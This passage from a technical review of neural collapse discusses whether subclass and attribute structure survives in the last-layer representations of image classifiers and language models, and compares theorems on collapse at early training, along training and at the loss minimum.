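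The within-class variation behind a high NC1 could come from subclasses or from unstructured noise, so a high value is not evidence of subclasses. Distinguishing the two requires subclass labels, clustering or a probe, whether NC1 is high or low.

### Differences that the network does not use

If all the representations of a class were exactly equal, no probe could recover anything about its subclasses. Exact equality requires $\Sigma_W$ to be zero, but NC1 can be zero while representations still vary in directions perpendicular to the differences between class means. Rounding can also erase very small differences. Most networks store activations as 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.0000001 apart near 1, so a much smaller offset along the first axis of the example would disappear.

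A subclass difference that survives in the representations may still have no effect on the network's predictions. Suppose the classifier in the two-dimensional example computes the scores $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$, where $x_1$ is the horizontal coordinate. If the offset is vertical, both subclasses of a class get the same scores apart from noise, even though a probe can separate them almost perfectly. If the offset is horizontal, the right-hand class has subclasses at $x_1 = 0.95$ and $x_1 = 1.05$, and the network assigns them to that class with probabilities of about 97.8% and 98.5%, so its prediction is the same for both. The vertical difference becomes useful only when someone trains a new classifier on the representations.

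## Does the input structure fade if training goes on?

After 1,000 epochs of training on coarse labels, Yang and colleagues could still distinguish airplanes from dogs in their network's representations. Zhao and colleagues argued in June 2026 that such structure is temporary. In their account, a network first arranges its representations by what the inputs have in common, then, with enough capacity and time, moves to an arrangement that depends only on the labels. They present this as an answer to a puzzle that the image experiments left open, but their evidence comes from small artificial languages.

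### Three artificial languages

A language model predicts the next word of a text from its context, the words before it. In the artificial languages, contexts share hidden attributes, but each context has exactly one correct next symbol. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict only that symbol.

The first language has two colours and four shapes, and its eight labels are combinations such as "red circle". Each input consists of a unique identification number, a shade of the colour and a variant of the shape. For instance, the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". No symbol stands for red in general, and the one-hot labels do not connect red circles with red squares.

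The second language imitates a simple sentence, and the network has to predict its object. The subject and the verb each belong to one of ten categories, and together these determine the object's category. Some verb categories are much more common than others, so the labels are unbalanced.

In the third language, brackets group the symbols into a tree, and every symbol has a category. The missing last symbol must have the same category as one earlier symbol, and the shape of the tree, rather than a fixed position in the sequence, determines which one.

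The table shows the range of networks they trained on each language, always for 10,000 epochs. Width is the number of entries in a representation.

| Language | Examples | Labels | Widths | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 800 | 8 | 4 to 64 | 1 to 8 |
| Sentence | 10,000 | 100 | 32 to 256 | 2 to 6 |
| Tree | 2,000 | 16 | 8 to 256 | 4 to 8 |

### Comparing similarity matrices

To follow the arrangement during training, Zhao and colleagues computed the inner product $G_{ij}=h_i^\top h_j$ for every pair of training examples and correlated this matrix with two templates. In the first language, the semantic template contains the number of attributes that two examples share (2, 1 or 0), and the label-only template contains 1 if two examples have the same label and 0 otherwise. For the unbalanced second language, they replaced the label-only template with the geometry Thrampoulidis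 and colleagues had derived for unequal classes.

A network can fit the labels perfectly with either arrangement. Suppose it uses six numbers, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a red circle becomes $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$. The inner product of two such vectors is the number of attributes the two inputs share. Adding the entries for "red" and "circle" gives 2 for a red circle and at most 1 for anything else, so a linear classifier can recover all eight labels.

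The two templates are also correlated, because examples with the same label share both attributes. In the first language, the correlation is 5/7, or about 0.71. A fully collapsed network would therefore still score 0.71 on the semantic template, so a fall from 1 to 0.71 would mean a complete loss of the structure between labels.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this overlap by repeating the analysis on pairs with different labels only. One of their measures is

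$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\{G_{ij}:\text{at least one shared attribute}\}-\operatorname{mean}\{G_{ij}:\text{none}\},$$

where both averages leave out pairs with the same label. It is 1 for the six-number arrangement above and 0 under full collapse. In all three languages it rose early in training and fell later, so the early structure was more than a side effect of grouping examples by label.

### How far the structure faded

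In the colour-and-shape language, the largest network's similarity matrix at epoch 30 clearly showed the graded pattern of shared attributes. For some networks, the correlation with the semantic template came close to 1. By epoch 10,000 the graded pattern had weakened and the matrix was close to the label-only template. NC1 also fell during training, and NC2 fell most in the larger networks.

Wider networks had a higher semantic peak and a fuller collapse afterwards. Some of this follows from geometry, since a simplex ETF with eight classes needs seven dimensions and networks of width 4 or 6 have too few. The shared-attribute arrangement needs only four dimensions after centring, one for colour and three for shape. But a shortage of dimensions can't explain why the semantic structure appears, because it was strongest in networks that had more than enough dimensions for the ETF.

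In the second language, the representations went through the same sequence but did not collapse fully. At epoch 10,000, examples with different labels still had somewhat similar representations, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the unequal label frequencies. The remaining similarity did not exactly match the geometry predicted for unequal classes.

In the tree language, the semantic structure peaked later, and examples were still faintly grouped by category at the end. The networks of width 8 and 16 kept the most structure, while those of width 64 and 128 peaked higher and then lost more. Width 8 is too small for a simplex ETF with 16 classes, but width 16 is just large enough, so a lack of dimensions explains only part of this difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree is harder to learn and that limited width makes it harder for a network to move away from the simpler arrangement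 by category.

These results are for the last layer. In the colour-and-shape language, earlier layers could still show the shared attributes after the last layer had come to depend more on the labels. Similarly, the early layers of image networks trained on random labels kept most of their information about the real classes, as measured by probes.

### Structure between labels and within a label

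The attributes in these languages are broader than the labels, since "red" covers four labels. When the similarity between red circles and red squares fades, the class means have moved relative to one another. But airplanes and dogs share a label in Coarse CIFAR-10, so the difference between them is part of the spread within a class.

Fine CIFAR-10 is closer to the language experiments, because its original classes were broader than its labels. The structure of those classes also weakened late in training but had not disappeared by the end. So the image and language experiments mostly agree about structure between labels, and the Coarse CIFAR-10 result doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' account, in which labels determine the representation by the end of training.

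The first language does contain subclasses comparable to airplanes and dogs. Each label covers nine combinations, such as a dark red small circle and a light red one. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether these stayed apart, and the fall in NC1 doesn't show whether they did.

Subclass accuracy in Xue and colleagues' network fell late in training, which showed that structure within a label can fade too, at least under a supervised contrastive loss.

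### Broad categories come first in image classifiers

*Hypernym Bias* reports a similar sequence in networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The experimenters sorted the classes into three broad categories: 522 kinds of artefact, 398 kinds of animal and 80 others. If a network called a terrier a spaniel, they counted the answer as wrong for the thousand classes but right for the broad categories. For comparison, they sorted the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes.

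A ResNet-50 eventually identified the correct class for 79% of images, the correct broad category for 97.7% and the correct random group for 87.6%. Because the three tasks differ in difficulty, the experimenters measured how long the network took to reach 95% of its best accuracy on each. It took 6 epochs for the broad categories and 64 for the random groups. The network trained on the same thousand labels throughout, and these labels don't indicate which classes are animals.

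Accuracy shows what a network learns first, but not whether the structure later fades from its representations. To test this, the experimenters compared the distances between classes in the network with those in WordNet, the database of words arranged by meaning from which ImageNet takes its classes. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then declined. They measured the network's distances after compressing the representations with UMAP, which mainly preserves neighbourhoods, so the decline may not exactly reflect the distances in the original representations.

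They also trained a ResNet-152 with Papyan and colleagues' settings, and found that some signs of collapse appeared earlier for the three broad categories than for the thousand classes. But the collapse on ImageNet was only moderate, so the relations between classes weakened in these runs but did not vanish.

### How long collapse can take

Within-class spread can keep shrinking long after a network has fitted its training data. Sakamoto and Sato derived two time scales for gradient descent with a squared-error loss, under conditions on the network's shape and starting weights. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the numbers of steps are of order

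$$\tau_1\sim\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_1},\qquad \tau_2\sim\frac{1}{\lambda\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_2}.$$

After $\tau_1$ steps, the loss (including its penalty) is at most $\epsilon_1$. After $\tau_2$ steps, the within-class variance relative to the squared size of the representations is of order $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$.

The second time contains an extra factor of $1/\lambda$. With the weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ that Yang and colleagues used in their main run, this factor is 2,000. The formulas leave out constants and give a sufficient number of steps, not a necessary one, so they can't predict when a ResNet-18 will collapse. But they make it plausible that 1,000 epochs are too few to reach the end state.

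Subclasses can stay separable however small the spread becomes. A longer training run would therefore need measurements of both the distance between the airplane and dog representations and the ratio of that distance to the scatter within each subclass.

### What else could explain the conflict?

The language networks trained for 10,000 epochs, ten times as many as the longest run Yang and colleagues report, but an epoch on a small dataset involves few updates. The colour-and-shape language had one update per epoch, or 10,000 in total. The batch sizes for the other languages give about 200,000 updates for the sentences and 40,000 for the trees. If the image network used batches of 128, a common choice, its 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 would be about 390,000 updates. It therefore probably had more updates than the language networks, though it saw each example fewer times.

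Differences in width seem unlikely to explain why the ResNet-18 kept its subclasses apart. It has 512 features for five coarse labels, far more than a simplex ETF needs, and in the languages more width led to fuller collapse. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian clusters, though, wider hidden layers kept subclasses further apart. Width may affect structure within labels differently from structure between them, but neither group varied width while measuring both.

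Normalisation is another possible explanation. Transformers usually rescale each representation just before the final classifier, whereas a ResNet-18 normalises activations inside its layers but doesn't fix the length of its last-layer representation. In a simplified model, Zhao and colleagues found that the shared attributes persist to the end of training unless the model rescales every representation to length one, but they didn't test this by removing normalisation from their transformers.

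The identification numbers may also matter. In the first two languages, each example's number is its own symbol, and the network can change the vector for that symbol without directly changing any other example's input. This brings the languages closer to the unconstrained features model, where each representation moves independently, than photographs, which have no such symbol. The description of the tree language doesn't mention identification numbers, and networks trained on it collapsed less, but it differs from the other languages in too many ways to show whether the numbers matter. Training on the first language without the numbers would be a better test.

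### Shared next words as a source of structure

In ordinary text, contexts can also become similar because they share next words. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) examines which of the resulting distinctions a model learns first. The analysis starts from a table with one row per word and one column per distinct context. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. Zhao and Thrampoulidis subtract each column's average, then use the singular value decomposition to split the table into perpendicular directions.

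In a squared-error version of the unconstrained features model with very small starting values, each direction stays near zero and then grows abruptly. Direction $k$ appears at a time proportional to $1/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is its singular value.

A small example shows why models tend to learn broad distinctions first. Suppose the words are dog, cat, rose and tulip. One context can precede either animal, another can precede either plant, and each of four other contexts precedes only one word. The direction that separates animals from plants has a singular value of $\sqrt3$, while those that separate dog from cat and rose from tulip have a singular value of 1. The model should therefore learn to tell animals from plants in about 58% of the time it takes to learn to tell dogs from cats.

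Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw this order in a two-layer transformer. It distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer properties, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

The same calculation gives no such order for balanced one-hot labels, because all the nonzero singular values are equal. ImageNet's labels are one-hot and its classes are nearly balanced, so the calculation can't explain why its broad categories come first. Similarities between the photographs are the more likely reason.

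If contexts repeat, the structure that comes from shared next words doesn't have to fade. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* predicts that contexts with the same possible next words end up aligned, while a separate part of the class scores encodes how frequent each word is. The researchers tested this by training a four-layer transformer on about 3,050 contexts, only about 400 of them distinct, from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. Once the loss was within about 0.0001 of its lowest possible value, the representations closely resembled the predicted geometry.

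However, Zhao and colleagues point out that most long contexts occur only once in training, with a single next word, so different next words no longer link them. The first few words of a text do repeat, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether these short contexts help a model learn structure that it later uses in longer ones.

### Why language models collapse only partially

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four ways language modelling differs from the classification tasks where collapse usually appears. They treat each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as a class.

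1. There are far more classes than features. Their version of TinyStories has 29,233 tokens, and the widest of their models has 1,024 features, so the class means can't form a simplex ETF.
2. The classes are very unequal in size.
3. The same context can have different next tokens. Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma.
4. Training usually stops after a few epochs, long before the loss could approach zero.

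Researchers trained models with 30 combinations of width and depth for 1, 3 or 10 epochs. The models moved part of the way towards neural collapse. The spread within each class fell with more width, more training and stronger weight decay, and the class means became more evenly spaced in all directions. But the classifier weights didn't line up with the class means.

The trend with size is less certain than it looks, because of how Wu and Papyan measure spread. For classes $c$ and $c'$ with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_{c'}^2$, they use

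$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^4}.$$

The usual measure divides by the squared distance. If it divides by the fourth power instead, doubling every representation cuts the result to a quarter, even though the arrangement is the same. Wu and Papyan also report that class means grow longer with width and training, so some of the apparent collapse may be a change of scale.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) traces a false trend in an earlier version of the paper to this fourth-power measure. With the usual measure, 14 language models from three families showed no consistent trend towards collapse as model size increased.

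### Where the variation goes in language models

Abrahao divides the variance of a model's representations into three parts: variation among contexts with the same next token, variation among the means of different tokens in the same category, and variation between categories. Abrahao formed the categories by clustering the token means into ten groups.

In 13 of the 14 models, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance, and differences between categories accounted for 4% to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, with 69% and 28%. These models are very far from the collapse seen in small image classifiers.

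Abrahao argues that this variation stores information about the context, and proves a lower bound on it for a category with two tokens, $a$ and $b$. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to $a$ when the next token is one of the two, and let $\bar q$ be its average over contexts. Let $I$ be the information that the context provides about the choice. If the classifier weights for $a$ and $b$ differ by a vector of length at most $R$, the variance $D$ of the category's representations satisfies

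$$D\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

The proof has three steps. First, if the context provides information, $q$ must vary between contexts. Second, when the difference between two scores changes, the probability computed from them changes by at most a quarter as much. Third, with weights of limited size, the scores can vary only if the representations do.

For example, suppose $q$ is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the rest. Then $I$ is about 0.37 nats, and with $R=1$ the variance must be at least 1.47. If the context did not affect the choice, the bound would be zero.

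The paper's title claims more than this bound establishes. If all contexts before $a$ collapse to one point and all contexts before $b$ collapse to another, the category still has variance because the two points differ, and the bound holds. The bound therefore doesn't rule out ordinary neural collapse with tokens as classes, or require tokens of the same category to be closer to each other than to other tokens.

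Contexts with the same next token keep different representations for a simpler reason. Two contexts may both be followed by "dog" but differ in how likely "cat" is to come next. The model computes its probabilities only from the representation, so it can't give both contexts the right probabilities if their representations are identical.

### Category structure during pretraining

To see whether category structure fades in real models, Abrahao measured the same shares at saved stages of training. In the Pythia models, the share between categories started at about 3%, rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, and then fell to about 6%. In four of the six sizes measured, it later grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. It barely recovered in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and in the 1-billion-parameter model it declined overall to under 5%.

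The one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model followed a similar course. Its share between categories was 20.1% after about a billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. Abrahao set four criteria before this test, and the model met three.

The clusters came from each model's final state, which alone could make the categories look clearer towards the end of training. But when Abrahao grouped OLMo-2's tokens by part of speech instead, the share still peaked at 12.8%, fell to 5.0% and recovered to 8.4%.

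Abrahao concludes that the partial recovery contradicts the steady fading that Zhao and colleagues found. The recovery is evidence against extending their result to ordinary pretraining. But Zhao and colleagues trained on the same examples thousands of times, and they say the outcome could differ if a model sees only fresh data. Their claim is also about networks with enough capacity to reach the label-only arrangement, and language models with more tokens than features can't reach the simplex form of it.

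The two studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues compared similarity patterns at the last layer, while Abrahao measured variance one layer earlier. A category's share of the variance can fall because contexts spread out, even if the categories stay equally far apart. For the same reason, the later recovery may not mean that the categories moved further apart.

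## What does theory predict once the inputs are part of the model?

Experiments with coarse labels and artificial languages both found input structure that the unconstrained features model can't predict, because it leaves out the inputs. Several groups have since proved theorems about networks that receive inputs, although most of these networks are much simpler than a ResNet. Some of the theorems describe the start of training and others describe the minimum of the loss, so two theorems can make opposite predictions for the same data and both be correct.

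### Four clusters and two labels

Yang and colleagues proved a theorem about a miniature version of their coarse-label experiment. The $n$ inputs come in equal numbers from four Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster means are perpendicular and have length $\tau$, and every coordinate of an input has independent noise of variance $\kappa^2$. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label $+1$, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label $-1$. The network has $m$ hidden units, and its output is the sum of their activations:

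$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sigma(w_r^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\tfrac13z^3\ \text{ for } |z|\le 1.$$

Outside this range, the activation continues as a straight line. The representation is the list of hidden activations. The hidden weights start at random values with standard deviation $\omega$, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the loss $-\tfrac12\,y f(x)$.

The theorem describes the network after roughly $1/(\eta\omega\tau^3)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With high probability, two examples from cluster 1 then have much more similar representations than one from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2, even though all of them have the same label.

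The main step of the proof is to split the input to a hidden unit into two parts. For example $i$ of cluster 1, $w^\top x_i=\zeta+\varphi_i$, where $\zeta$ comes from the cluster mean and $\varphi_i$ from the noise in that example. The slope of the activation is $z^2$, so while $\varphi_i$ is small, one training step changes the two parts by about

$$\Delta\zeta\approx\frac{\eta\tau^2}{8}\,\zeta^2,\qquad \Delta\varphi_i\approx\frac{\eta\kappa^2d}{2n}\,\zeta^2 .$$

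All $n/4$ examples in the cluster push $\zeta$ in the same direction, but only example $i$ consistently pushes $\varphi_i$. The noise part therefore grows only $4\kappa^2d/(n\tau^2)$ times as fast as the mean part. In Yang and colleagues' example, with $\kappa=1$, $\tau=d^{0.52}$, $\omega=d^{-0.53}$, $m=\log d$ and $n=d^{0.32}$, this factor is $4d^{-0.36}$.

If $\zeta$ starts positive, it grows, and if it starts negative, it moves towards zero. Because the means are perpendicular, about a quarter of the units start with a positive value for cluster 1 and a negative one for cluster 2. These units come to respond to cluster 1 alone, and another quarter come to respond to cluster 2 alone. The output sums the units, so the network can give both clusters the same label while using different units for each.

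In a unit that responds only to cluster 1, the activations of two examples from that cluster differ by about $\zeta^2|\varphi_1-\varphi_2|$, while those of examples from different clusters differ by about $\zeta^3/3$ or more. The clusters are therefore well separated once $\zeta$ is much larger than the noise parts. The printed proof gives a stronger rate of separation, but it bounds the difference of two cubes by a multiple of the cubed difference. This bound fails for large numbers that are close together.

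The theorem also applies only when the inputs have an enormous number of dimensions. Its detailed version requires $8\kappa\sqrt d/\tau\le\tfrac18$. With the example parameters, this becomes $d^{0.02}\ge64$, so $d$ must be at least $2^{300}$, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Longer cluster means would relax this condition, but the theorem is best read as describing a trend in very high dimensions.

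The theorem also covers only early training. Its proof holds only while the input to every unit is at most 1 in size, and it doesn't establish that the network has fitted its labels by then. The loss is linear and has no minimum, so training has no late stage in which it approaches one. Yang and colleagues note that this loss approximates the more usual logistic loss when the outputs are small, but this too applies only early in training. The theorem therefore helps explain why subclasses form separate groups, but not why airplanes and dogs were still separate after 1,000 epochs.

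### When can a shallow network collapse?

In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling studied the minimum of the loss instead. They analysed two- and three-layer networks with ReLU units, classes of equal size, and penalties on the classifier and the last-layer representations. Because ReLU units can't output negative numbers, the best arrangement has perpendicular class means of equal length. Subtracting their average turns these means into a simplex ETF.

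No network can do better than representations that training could choose freely, as long as they contain no negative numbers. If a network can produce the collapsed arrangement on its training inputs, that arrangement is therefore its global minimum. For a two-layer network, this requires a weight vector $\beta_k$ for each class $k$ such that

$$\beta_k^\top x=1\ \text{ for every training input in class } k,\qquad \beta_k^\top x\le0\ \text{ for every other training input.}$$

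A unit with these weights gives every input in class $k$ the same activation and every other input zero. If no such $\beta_k$ exists, adding units doesn't help, because each extra unit would have to meet the same conditions. Whether a network of any width can produce these activations therefore depends only on the inputs and how the labels group them.

The conditions fail if flat boundaries can't separate the classes. They always hold if the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as training examples. We can then choose the value of $\beta_k^\top x$ for each training input separately, so collapse is possible even with random labels.

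Collapse usually fails when there are fewer input dimensions than examples per class, because $\beta_k$ then has to satisfy more equations than it has entries. In CIFAR-10, each class gives 5,000 equations in 3,072 unknowns, so a two-layer network of this kind almost certainly cannot collapse the dataset, however wide it is.

Between these cases, the result depends on how clearly the inputs form clusters. Hong and Ling analysed Gaussian clusters, one for each class, with $n$ examples per class and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For two classes with opposite means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, collapse is possible with high probability if $d$ is sufficiently above $n$ and

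$$\frac{\sigma}{\|\mu\|}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d-n}{d\log n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. Low noise can therefore make up for a shortage of dimensions. With $K$ classes, slightly more than $(K+1)n/2$ dimensions are enough whatever the noise. So input structure can make it easier for a network to reach an arrangement that no longer reflects that structure.

A third layer removes most of these restrictions. If no two inputs are parallel, a sufficiently wide first layer with random weights maps all $N$ training inputs to linearly independent vectors. The next layer can then collapse them under any labelling. A width of order $N\log N$ times a factor that depends on the inputs guarantees this. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that wide networks collapsed on random labels, although their experiments used ordinary weight decay.

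Yang and colleagues' four clusters also satisfy the condition for two layers, because they have far more dimensions than examples. With ReLU units and Hong and Ling's loss, clusters 1 and 2 would merge completely at the minimum. The theorem that these two clusters stay apart covers a different loss and an early stage of training, so the two results don't conflict.

A collapsed minimum may also be hard to reach. Hong and Ling trained two-layer networks for 100,000 epochs on two Gaussian classes with means of length 1. With noise of 0.18, NC1 ended below 0.0001 except in the case with the fewest dimensions. With noise of 0.8 or more, adding dimensions no longer lowered NC1, even though the collapsed minimum existed. They suggest that training was either very slow or stuck in a local minimum.

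Their three-layer networks, trained on 5,000 pictures of clothing, came closer to the predicted arrangement as the first layer got wider. With 20,000 units in that layer, the relative error in the arrangement was still on the order of 0.001.

In these theorems, the penalty applies to the classifier weights and the last-layer activations, but not to the weights of the earlier layers. Hong and Ling penalised activations because this is easier to analyse, and left weight decay for later work. Their results therefore show whether a network can bring unlike images together, but not whether ordinary weight decay would prevent this by penalising the large weights it might require.

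### How collapse can build up from layer to layer

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, proposed a mechanism that uses the inputs at every layer. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of a predictor's $K$ outputs with respect to the $d$ entries of its input. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is

$$M=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(x_i)J(x_i)^\top .$$

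For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top Mv$ is the average squared rate at which the outputs change as the input moves along $v$. It is large for directions that strongly affect the prediction and zero for those that don't affect it. Multiplying the inputs by $M^{1/2}$ therefore shrinks differences that don't affect the prediction.

The clearest case is a linear predictor $f(x)=\beta^\top x$ that fits the one-hot labels exactly, so that $\beta^\top x_i=y_i$. Its derivatives are the same everywhere, which gives $M=\beta\beta^\top$. After multiplication by $M^{1/2}$, the inner product of two training inputs is

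$$x_i^\top Mx_j=(\beta^\top x_i)^\top(\beta^\top x_j)=y_i^\top y_j .$$

This is 1 if the two inputs have the same label and 0 otherwise, so a single multiplication moves each class to one point and makes the classes perpendicular. The argument requires only that the predictor fits the labels. If the inputs are linearly independent, it applies equally to random labels, and airplanes and dogs would move to the same point if they shared a label.

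Beaglehole and colleagues studied an algorithm called Deep RFM, which repeats this operation without training the layers jointly:

1. Scale each input to the layer to length one.
2. Fit a kernel predictor, which bases its output on how similar an input is to each training example.
3. Compute the predictor's AGOP and multiply the inputs by its square root.
4. Pass the result through a nonlinear layer with random weights, and start again.

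On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the inner products after 18 layers were close to those of fully collapsed classes. The AGOP multiplication produced all of the reduction in within-class spread. The random layers increased the spread but also made the data easier to fit with a nearly linear predictor at the next layer.

To state their theorem, let $G_l$ be the table of inner products after the AGOP multiplication at layer $l$, and let $Y^\top Y$ be the same table for the labels. Then

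$$\|G_{l+1}-Y^\top Y\|\le(1-\epsilon)\,\|G_l-Y^\top Y\|+\text{a small error}.$$

With $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, ten layers would reduce the distance from collapse about a thousandfold, unless the error term dominates first. The proof treats the kernels as linear with a small nonlinear correction, and it requires linearly independent inputs. The raw pixels of photographs in a large dataset aren't linearly independent, but a wide layer can produce representations that are, and collapse can start from that layer.

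Beaglehole and colleagues also proved which kernel is best when one minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the predictor and can freely choose the kernel's table of similarities. The unique best table has a 1 for every pair with the same label and a 0 for every other pair, so it depends only on the labels, even though the mechanism starts from the inputs.

In experiments on trained networks, Beaglehole and colleagues split each weight matrix into $W=USV^\top$ and measured within-class spread, relative to between-class spread, after each part. Most of the reduction came from $SV^\top$, which stretches and shrinks directions, and not from the ReLU units. The matrix $W^\top W=VS^2V^\top$ also resembled the AGOP at the same layer. Their similarity averaged 0.74 for both a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a perceptron on MNIST, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated directions would score at most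 about 0.04. These networks started with small weights, which is when the resemblance is most reliable.

A nonlinear predictor may preserve some subclass structure. If it uses one set of features to recognise airplanes and another to recognise dogs, its AGOP contains both sets, so multiplying by the AGOP need not immediately remove the difference between airplanes and dogs. This might explain why a partly collapsed network still has separate subclasses, but Beaglehole and colleagues did not test coarse labels.

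### One training step and the final minimum

Zhao and colleagues built a model to explain why attribute structure faded in their artificial languages, and used it to analyse both the start and end of training. An input consists of a unique identification number and symbols for shared attributes, such as "red" and "circle". The model learns a vector for each symbol, adds up an input's vectors and rescales the sum to length one. A linear classifier then predicts the label. They call the model a spherical bag-of-words model because it ignores the order of the symbols and places every representation on a sphere.

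For their proofs, they fixed the classifier vectors $w_1,\dots,w_K$ as a simplex ETF and trained only the symbol vectors. Let each label have $m$ examples, and let $s_{jk}$ be the number of attributes that labels $j$ and $k$ share. Their first theorem assumes that at the start:

- the model gives all labels nearly equal probability;
- the sums of symbol vectors have nearly equal lengths;
- these sums are barely aligned with the correct classifier vectors.

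One step of gradient descent then changes the sum for an example with label $k$ by approximately

$$\alpha\eta\left(w_k+m\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{jk}\,w_j\right),$$

where $1/\alpha$ is the typical starting length. The first term comes from the example's own identification number. The second arises because every example with label $j$ pulls the vectors for its attributes towards $w_j$, which also moves all other examples that contain those attributes.

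Suppose the language with two colours and four shapes has five examples per label. A red circle then moves 11 units towards its own label's classifier vector and 5 units towards the vector of each of the four labels that share its colour or shape. It is not pulled towards the other three. Red circles and red squares therefore move in similar directions, although their one-hot labels are no more alike than any other two.

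According to the second theorem, if training reaches a global minimum, each representation points exactly along the classifier vector for its label, and the shared attributes no longer have any effect. The proof relies on the identification numbers, which let the model move each representation independently. As in the unconstrained features model, the loss then splits into a separate problem for each example, and the best direction depends only on the label.

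Without the identification numbers, the model could not reach the label-only arrangement. The sum for each input would be a colour vector plus a shape vector, so the sum for a red circle minus the sum for a red square would equal the sum for a blue circle minus the sum for a blue square. But any four vectors from an eight-class simplex ETF are linearly independent, so no choice of positive lengths can satisfy this equation. This is a calculation from the model, not a result in the paper.

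Rescaling to length one matters too, although Zhao and colleagues give no proof that the attribute structure survives without it. It probably survives because a model with unlimited lengths can bring the loss towards zero from any arrangement that classifies the examples correctly. The loss then no longer favours the simplex ETF, and the shared symbols keep the advantage they gained early.

In simulations with 40 examples and 100,000 training steps, the representations first became similar to the attribute pattern and later approached the simplex ETF. This happened whether the classifier was fixed or trained, though training it delayed the change. The theorems cover only one step and an assumed endpoint, and they don't estimate how long the attribute structure lasts.

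### Following training to its limit

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves what happens when training continues indefinitely, without assuming that it reaches a minimum. The paper studies a two-layer ReLU network with very small initial weights and no weight decay. All the weights are trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

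Their main condition on the data is that any two inputs have a positive inner product if they share a label and a negative one if they don't. Under this and some further conditions, the representation of an input $x$ in class $k$ approaches, up to a common scale,

$$h(x)=s_k\,(u_k^\top x)\,\bar\phi_k .$$

The vectors $\bar\phi_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to one another, $s_k$ is a constant for the class, and $u_k$ is the direction that maximizes the smallest projection of any input in the class. The representations of each class therefore end up on a single line, but their positions on that line still depend on the inputs.

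The proof divides training into two stages. While the weights are tiny, the weight vector of each active unit turns towards the inputs of one class, so inputs from different classes come to activate different units. As the weights grow further, the weight vectors of all the units for a given class end up pointing along $u_k$. From then on, an input's representation depends only on its class and its projection on $u_k$.

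Suppose airplanes and dogs share a label, and their projections on $u_k$ are 1 and 2. Dog representations would then be twice as long as airplane representations, so a simple probe could tell them apart and NC1 would not reach zero. Rescaling the representations to length one would remove the difference, just as it removes the attribute structure in the bag-of-words model. But even this network merges the two subclasses if their projections are the same.

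Most experiments on this question don't meet the condition on the inputs. Yang and colleagues' clusters violate it because the means of clusters with the same label are perpendicular, so examples that share a label don't reliably have positive inner products. Random labels violate it whenever two similar photographs get different labels. Raw photographs violate it under any labels because pixel values are never negative, although subtracting an average image can help. Min and colleagues report that simple real data approximately satisfy the condition and give results that match the theorem.

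Other proofs use different assumptions. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* analyzes a very wide three-layer network with a squared-error loss. It first proves that within-class spread is small wherever both the loss and its gradient are small, then that gradient flow reaches such a point. Min and colleagues cite another proof, by Jacot and colleagues, for wide networks with a squared-error loss and weight decay.

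*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the result about the global minimum to two widely used architectures. Zhao and colleagues cite it as one of the settings in which the unconstrained features model has been rigorously justified. But the result doesn't show that training reaches the global minimum, and in Hong and Ling's runs on noisy data it apparently didn't.

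### Early training, the minimum and real images

The table compares the theorems by the inputs they require and the stage they describe.

| Theorem | Inputs | Stage | Effect of the inputs on the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Four separated Gaussian clusters | Early training | Clusters with the same label stay apart |
| Zhao and colleagues, one step | Shared attributes and unique numbers | First step | Inputs with shared attributes move in similar directions |
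| Beaglehole and colleagues, Deep RFM | Linearly independent | One layer to the next | Shrinks with depth |
| Min and colleagues | Positive inner products within classes, negative between them | Limit of training | Only on length |
| Zhao and colleagues, minimum | Shared attributes and unique numbers | Global minimum | None |
| Hong and Ling, three layers | No two parallel | Global minimum | None, if the first layer is wide enough |

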